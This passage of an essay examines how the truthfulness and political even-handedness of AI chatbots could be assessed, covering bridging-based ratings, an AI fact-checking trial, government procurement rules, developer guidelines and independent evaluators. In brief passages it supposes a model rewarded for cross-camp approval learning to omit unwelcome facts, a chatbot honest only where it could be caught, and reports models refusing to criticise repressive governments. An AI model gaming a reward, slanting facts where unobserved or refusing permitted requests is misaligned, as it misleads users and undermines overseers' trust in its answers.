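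The Post's 30-word limit leaves little room for two arguments. Some users do want short answers, so the format has some justification, but the results apply only to chatbots given those instructions. A better test would use several formats and report how much the results vary. Westwood and colleagues asked readers whether an answer seemed slanted, which replaces the reporter's judgement with the readers'.

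### Scoring by approval from both sides

Another approach is to let people who disagree do the grading together. Bridging means ranking content by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by average approval. X uses it to decide which Community Notes to display. Users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm finds the numbers that best fit this equation:

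rating = general mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater effect is higher for people who rate everything generously. The algorithm works out the viewpoints, which are positive or negative numbers, from who agrees with whom, so nobody has to state their politics. In practice, the raters' viewpoints largely match left and right. When a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, the last term raises the predicted rating. The note effect is the approval that shared politics doesn't explain, and X displays a note if its note effect is high enough.

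Suppose two camps are the same size. The first note gets 95% approval from one camp and 45% from the other, and the second note gets 65% from both. The first note has the higher average approval, 70% to 65%. But a simple bridging rule scores each note by its approval in the camp that likes it less, so the second note wins, 65% to 45%.

Community Notes' equation is less strict than that. If the general mean is 0.5, the camps' viewpoints are 1 and −1, and all raters are equally generous, the first note has a note effect of 0.20 and a viewpoint of 0.25. This gives its ratings of 0.95 (0.5 + 0.20 + 0.25) and 0.45 (0.5 + 0.20 − 0.25). The second note has a note effect of 0.15 and a viewpoint of 0, so the first note still scores slightly higher, even though it is divisive.

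The equation does prevent a large camp from getting a note displayed just because it has more raters. Suppose a third note gets 95% approval from one camp and 25% from the other, and nine tenths of its raters belong to the first camp. Its overall approval is 88%, but its note effect is only 0.10, which ranks it below the note that both camps gave 65%. X's real system also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings before X will display it.

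### A trial of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether an LLM could write notes that people on both sides would find helpful. From November 2025 to January 2026, their LLM searched the web and X for evidence and published 1,614 notes on X posts. X labelled these notes as AI-written. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 users rated notes of both kinds.

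X displayed 13% of the LLM's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the comparison is unfair to the LLM because it could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post. Its notes tended to appear later and so got about half as many ratings, which X's algorithm penalizes. Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The LLM's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Gaining approval from the left and centre without losing it on the right is useful, but it falls short of winning over both sides.

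Li and Bakker also reran X's algorithm using only people who had rated every note on a post. The LLM's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18, but were not clearly more likely to qualify for display. The LLM did best on health and conspiracy theories, which have well-established sources to cite, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Its notes were longer and included more links, which may have made them seem more helpful whether or not they were more accurate.

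### Is approval from both sides evidence of truth?

Li and Bakker measured what raters thought of the notes but didn't check whether the notes were true. Approval from both sides is evidence of a note's truth only if true notes get such approval more often than false ones.

People on opposite sides tend to make different mistakes, so their agreement should be better evidence than agreement within one side, just as agreement between two chatbots is better evidence when their errors are independent. Ben's approval of a note that hurts his own side is especially informative because he had a motive to reject it.

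But opposing camps also share mistakes. Both might approve a note that repeated a popular superstition about mirrors, because belief in it is unrelated to party. Raters may not open a note's links, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are bad at noticing false claims in conversation. Both sides may also approve a note because it is polite.

Even if approval from both camps is good evidence that a note is true, a lack of it may be only weak evidence that the note is false. Suppose that half of all notes are true, and that both camps approve of 20% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones. A note that both camps approve of is then 83% likely to be true. A note without approval from both camps is still 45% likely to be true, compared with 50% before anyone rated it. Ben's camp might reject an accurate note stating that the right has committed more attacks, whatever the evidence,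 and X would then never display it.

These percentages are invented. Researchers could find real ones by comparing approval of true and false notes on questions whose recorded answers both camps accept. They should measure political topics separately, because approval is probably a weaker sign of truth there than it is for notes about, say, a fake shark photograph.

Using bridging to train an AI would be riskier than using it to rank notes people have already written. An AI rewarded for pleasing both camps could learn to leave out whatever either side dislikes, including important facts. A safer use is to have both camps approve the test before they see any results. Anna's and Ben's camps could agree on what counts as an attack, which court records to consult and how to treat riots, and graders could then score every chatbot against the resulting count. Ben might still dislike the answer,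 but he would have to explain why he had accepted the method.

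## Who should set the standard of truth for AI?

Anna's and Ben's camps have never agreed on how to count attacks. For now, the companies that build chatbots mostly decide which claims their chatbots present as settled facts, and governments have begun to set rules too. Independent evaluators could take over the job, or several evaluators could compete for users' trust. The job could also stay with the journalists, teachers and others who already share and debate information. All of these groups will sometimes get facts wrong, so it matters who could catch and correct their mistakes.

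### Governments

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

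Anna and Ben could probably both accept the first principle. But the order lets agency heads decide whether a model complies, and it settles some disputes in advance by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Whether employers reject equally qualified applicants because of their race is partly a factual question, which researchers can study by sending employers identical CVs under different names. A chatbot that accurately reported such a study might satisfy the first principle and still look ideological to an official applying the second.

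The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Schaul reports that some Democrats feared it would tilt AI to the right. But one of the order's rules, a demand for openness, should help people on either side, because vendors can meet it by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. An agency that bought Grok on those terms could have learned that xAI had instructed the model to treat media viewpoints as biased.

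In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into purchasing rules. Under its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must request four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Results of bias tests are on a second list, which agencies can use if they think they need more information, so a vendor can win a contract without showing anyone a test of political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias, which is more than the memo requires.

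Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for barely scrutinizing existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final version took effect on October 19, 2026, and overrides any conflicting company policy.

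That version requires less of vendors but leaves officials a lot of discretion. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), vendors need only make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and the ban on partisan judgements is gone. But the government may test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. Vendors must also report any change that makes a model materially more biased or less truthful, and they have seven days to do so.

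Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and thought they showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worries that officials could use it to reject vendors whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

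A vendor that fears trouble over an accurate but sensitive answer might train its model to avoid the subject, even if officials never suspend anyone. A later administration that Anna prefers could use the same words against whatever it considers ideological.

The order's two principles remain in force. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon told its purchasing staff in a memo that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The Pentagon was adding the principles to its contracts fifteen months after Trump signed the order, although GSA had by then removed most mentions of them from its own.

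The American rules cover only what the government buys, so a company that dislikes the government's standard can give up federal contracts and keep its other customers. China regulates the chatbots its public uses. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy of what their systems generate. These requirements can conflict. An accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would serve the goal of accuracy, but a provider that published one could expect punishment for violating "core socialist values".

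Repressive governments may also benefit from chatbots made elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments. This doesn't show that any government demanded the refusals, since models could also learn such caution from their training.

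### Developers

OpenAI is wary of judging morality. In explaining its Model Spec, it says that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it can't avoid judging facts, because its models have to answer factual questions.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the Model Spec's defaults, which apply unless a user asks for something else. Under this rule, when people disagree, the model should describe the significant views fairly, explain how well the evidence supports each and represent scientific consensus accurately. On uncertainty, the Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Which model comes first on a factual test depends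 on the same sort of choice about how heavily to penalize errors.

Anthropic's rules for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution, make a similar distinction. They require honesty because people must be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world", a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly and avoid false balance. Its confidence should follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree.

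These rules are sensible, but they would do little to help Anna and Ben. Both companies separate clear questions from contested ones, and Anna and Ben disagree about which kind theirs is. In practice, the company settles that through the examples and ratings it uses in training, which outsiders mostly can't see. Publishing the rules lets people object to them, but not to how the company applied them to a particular count of attacks.

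Anthropic tests Claude's political even-handedness by giving it matching requests from opposite political sides and having an AI model compare the quality of the two answers. It has published the test so that others can run it. Fortune's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’* (2025) reported the score for that year's model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced scores of 99% for three newer models.

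The Stochastic Parrot, a website that AI runs, tried its own small check in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). A judge model from another company rated two of the three Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. That is encouraging but can't confirm Anthropic's 99% score, because a model that was even-handed on only 92% of such pairs would still pass on all 36 about one time in 20.

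Matched requests from opposing sides are a good test of how a chatbot handles opinions, but a poor test of how it handles facts. If one person asks for the best case for the death penalty and another asks for the best case against it, both should get equally good help. But if Anna asks for evidence that the right has committed more attacks since 2016, and Ben asks for evidence that the left has, a truthful chatbot can't serve both equally well unless the evidence is evenly split. A company that trained for perfect symmetry on such questions would teach its chatbot to present a false balance.

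How politically biased an AI appears depends heavily on who designs the test. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. In The Washington Post's test eight months later, OpenAI's model looked far more biased. Both results could be right, because the Post asked only about politics, which few people ask ChatGPT about. But Ben is unlikely to accept the lower figure, because it comes from the company whose product he distrusts.

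### Independent evaluators

Evans and colleagues propose that two kinds of institution, rather than developers, set the standard of truth for AI. Certification bodies would assess whether an AI system is reliably truthful, including before its release. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, using a standard such as negligent falsehood. Industry could set up these bodies, or a government could create them by law.

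They think AI should meet a higher standard of truthfulness than people do. Laws against lying often require intent to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine, and one system could tell personalized lies to millions of people. High standards may also have fewer drawbacks for AI, because evaluators can monitor its statements more easily and few people would defend its right to lie.

Even an honest adjudicator would make mistakes, and as AI improved, a larger share of the rulings against it would be wrong. Suppose people challenge 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false, and the adjudicator judges 95% of both true and false statements correctly. It would rule against about 48 false statements and about 48 true ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 were false, nearly three quarters of the statements it ruled against would be true. A developer that trained its model to avoid penalties would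 then be teaching it to repeat the adjudicator's errors. People are also more likely to challenge answers they dislike, so a chatbot with more determined opponents could receive more rulings against it even if it were no less accurate than others.

Evans and colleagues worry most about political capture, in which whoever controls the body that judges AI truthfulness uses it for propaganda or censorship. They also worry that one official way of deciding what is true could accidentally become so entrenched that people can't correct it. They suggest leaving AI systems free to explore unpopular views, not binding adjudicators tightly to their past rulings, and keeping the rules from spreading to human speech. The aim would be to prevent egregious untruths without making every AI agree.

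These safeguards deal better with hardening than with capture. A body that is free to ignore its past rulings can correct old mistakes, but that freedom also lets a new majority drop rulings it finds inconvenient. Capture would be harder if members chosen by opposing camps both had to agree before the body condemned a statement, but then it could never condemn a falsehood that one whole camp believed. That may be acceptable if the body's only job is to stop egregious untruths, but it would leave Anna and Ben's disagreement unresolved.

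A more modest institution would record chatbots' answers without judging whether they are true. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring, which would let voters and lawmakers see how AI is affecting politics and influence what happens next. If a monitor asked every major chatbot the same questions each week and published the answers, anyone could see that an answer had changed after an election or a new system prompt. Anna and Ben would only have to trust the monitor to record the answers correctly.

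### Evaluators that users choose

If no single evaluator can satisfy both camps, each could have its own. Anna could follow ratings from a university and Ben could follow ratings from a conservative foundation, much as people choose newspapers. A government could not control all the ratings by taking over one evaluator, and rivals would be eager to point out an evaluator's embarrassing mistakes.

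One objection is that letting people choose their evaluators would divide them further. Most liberals and conservatives in He and colleagues' experiment chose the chatbot that drew on their own side's outlets, and they would probably choose evaluators the same way. An evaluator that depends on conservative subscribers for its income has little reason to tell them that the right has committed more attacks. If users never learn which ratings were wrong, they can come to trust a biased evaluator more than an accurate one, as in Gentzkow and colleagues' model.

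This objection is strong, but it depends on Ben otherwise listening to a common evaluator. If he already distrusts the university, its verdict has little influence on him, whereas an unwelcome verdict from his own foundation could change his mind.

Much depends on whether the evaluators grade the same answers and publish their work. Suppose both grade the same 1,000 answers from one chatbot and agree on 900. Anna and Ben could then accept those 900 grades without trusting each other's evaluator, and could see which 100 answers they disagree about. If each evaluator wrote its own questions and published only a total score, Anna and Ben would learn only whether their side's score was higher or lower.

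AI companies should also not be able to pick their own evaluator. A company that advertised only the most favorable of five ratings would mislead users, much as a chatbot does when it cites whichever of Ben's trusted publishers supports its claim. The problem is worse if the company pays for the rating, because evaluators then compete to be lenient.

### People who contest one another

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues against letting any central authority set the standard of truth for AI. It says that scientists can trust each other's findings, but most citizens hear about them through intermediaries such as journalists, teachers and campaigners. A central system would put AI above these intermediaries and use it to regulate what they say. The paper would instead make AI one more intermediary that can criticize the others and be criticized by them.

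The main argument is that a central system can't check itself. Its designers can't know that a claim is misinformation unless they know that their method of identifying misinformation is reliable, and they can't know that the method is reliable unless they know that the claims it identifies really are misinformation. They can test only a small sample of its decisions, so they depend on public debate to find the rest of its mistakes. That debate will stop if people come to treat the AI's verdicts as final.

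According to the paper, designers can't escape this circle by following expert consensus. Experts sometimes sign a joint statement for practical reasons despite their doubts, and a consensus can change. The philosopher Peter Vickers has collected 30 scientific facts that should last, including that the Sun is a star and that DNA is a double helix. These facts are secure partly because they are easy and have little to do with politics, so getting all 30 right would show little about an AI's reliability on disputed questions.

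True statements can also mislead. The paper's example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has received about one report of a death per 100,000 doses of Covid vaccine, and some of those deaths may have had other causes. The paper calls the phrase misleading even if the vaccine did cause some deaths, because it applies a far stricter safety standard than people use elsewhere. A fact-checker has to explain that comparison as well as judge whether the statement is true.

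The problem is less circular than the paper suggests. Designers can sometimes check a claim without relying on their own method, such as by seeing whether a forecast came true or finding a court record that settles what happened. But they usually can't do this for the claims people argue about most, so the case for keeping many critics seems good there.

Criticism can also mislead people. Tobacco companies contested the evidence on smoking for decades, and they had more money than most of the scientists they were arguing with. The paper argues that free speech isn't enough, and it warns that teaching citizens to spot misinformation may ask too much of them. It relies on intermediaries to spot it instead, but the intermediary Ben prefers may be the commentator who told him the chatbot was rigged.

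Chatbots' answers are also harder to contest than newspaper articles. A newspaper's rivals can read what it prints, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and someone else who asks the same question may get a different one. Intermediaries can still check these answers, as reporters did when they compared America.gov's answers with the president's claims and with the answers their colleagues got. A public record of chatbots' answers would make this work much easier. But if people ask chatbots instead of reading the news, fewer reporters will be employed to do it.

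### Could an AI earn trust by demonstration?

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue that to deserve trust, an AI would have to demonstrate competence, make falsifiable claims, and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They have in mind future systems that pursue knowledge without constant human direction and shape what people know. They also propose technical records of where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own abilities. They don't require the AI to understand anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

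People still have to accept a demonstration. Marchal and colleagues want AI to match both individual and collective norms about knowledge, but people in Anna and Ben's society don't share all of those norms with one another.

Competence is the hardest of the three to show them, because someone has to supply the right answers. They could agree on how senators voted, but they dispute the national count of attacks.

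Falsifiability is a more promising standard. A claim is falsifiable if some evidence could show it to be wrong. "The right has been more violent" is hard to test as it stands. If a chatbot instead listed every attack it had counted, with the date, the definition it used and a court record for each, Anna and Ben could check the list without first agreeing on whether it was accurate.

People can also check a chatbot's conduct for themselves. Anna and Ben could compare their transcripts to see whether the chatbot treated them alike. If it did, it could still be wrong because it relied on a bad database, but if it didn't, both of them would have a reason to distrust it.

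Ben may suspect that the chatbot is honest only where people can catch it slanting the facts. If so, a test on Senate votes would reassure him no more than one on eclipses. But once the chatbot has published its full list of attacks, he and Anna could pick entries at random and check them against court records, as he could with the count that Grok cited. This test works because the developer can't know in advance which entries they will check. Suppose Ben thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be honest or slanted on political violence. If an honest chatbot has a 90% chance of passing and a slanted one has a 30% chance, a pass should raise his confidence that it is honest to 75%.

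Ben could have someone he trusts do the checking alongside someone Anna trusts. Neither side would have to accept the other as a judge, but both would have to accept the lottery and the court records. If Ben thinks the courts falsify their records too, neither the chatbot nor a human expert would have any evidence left to show him.
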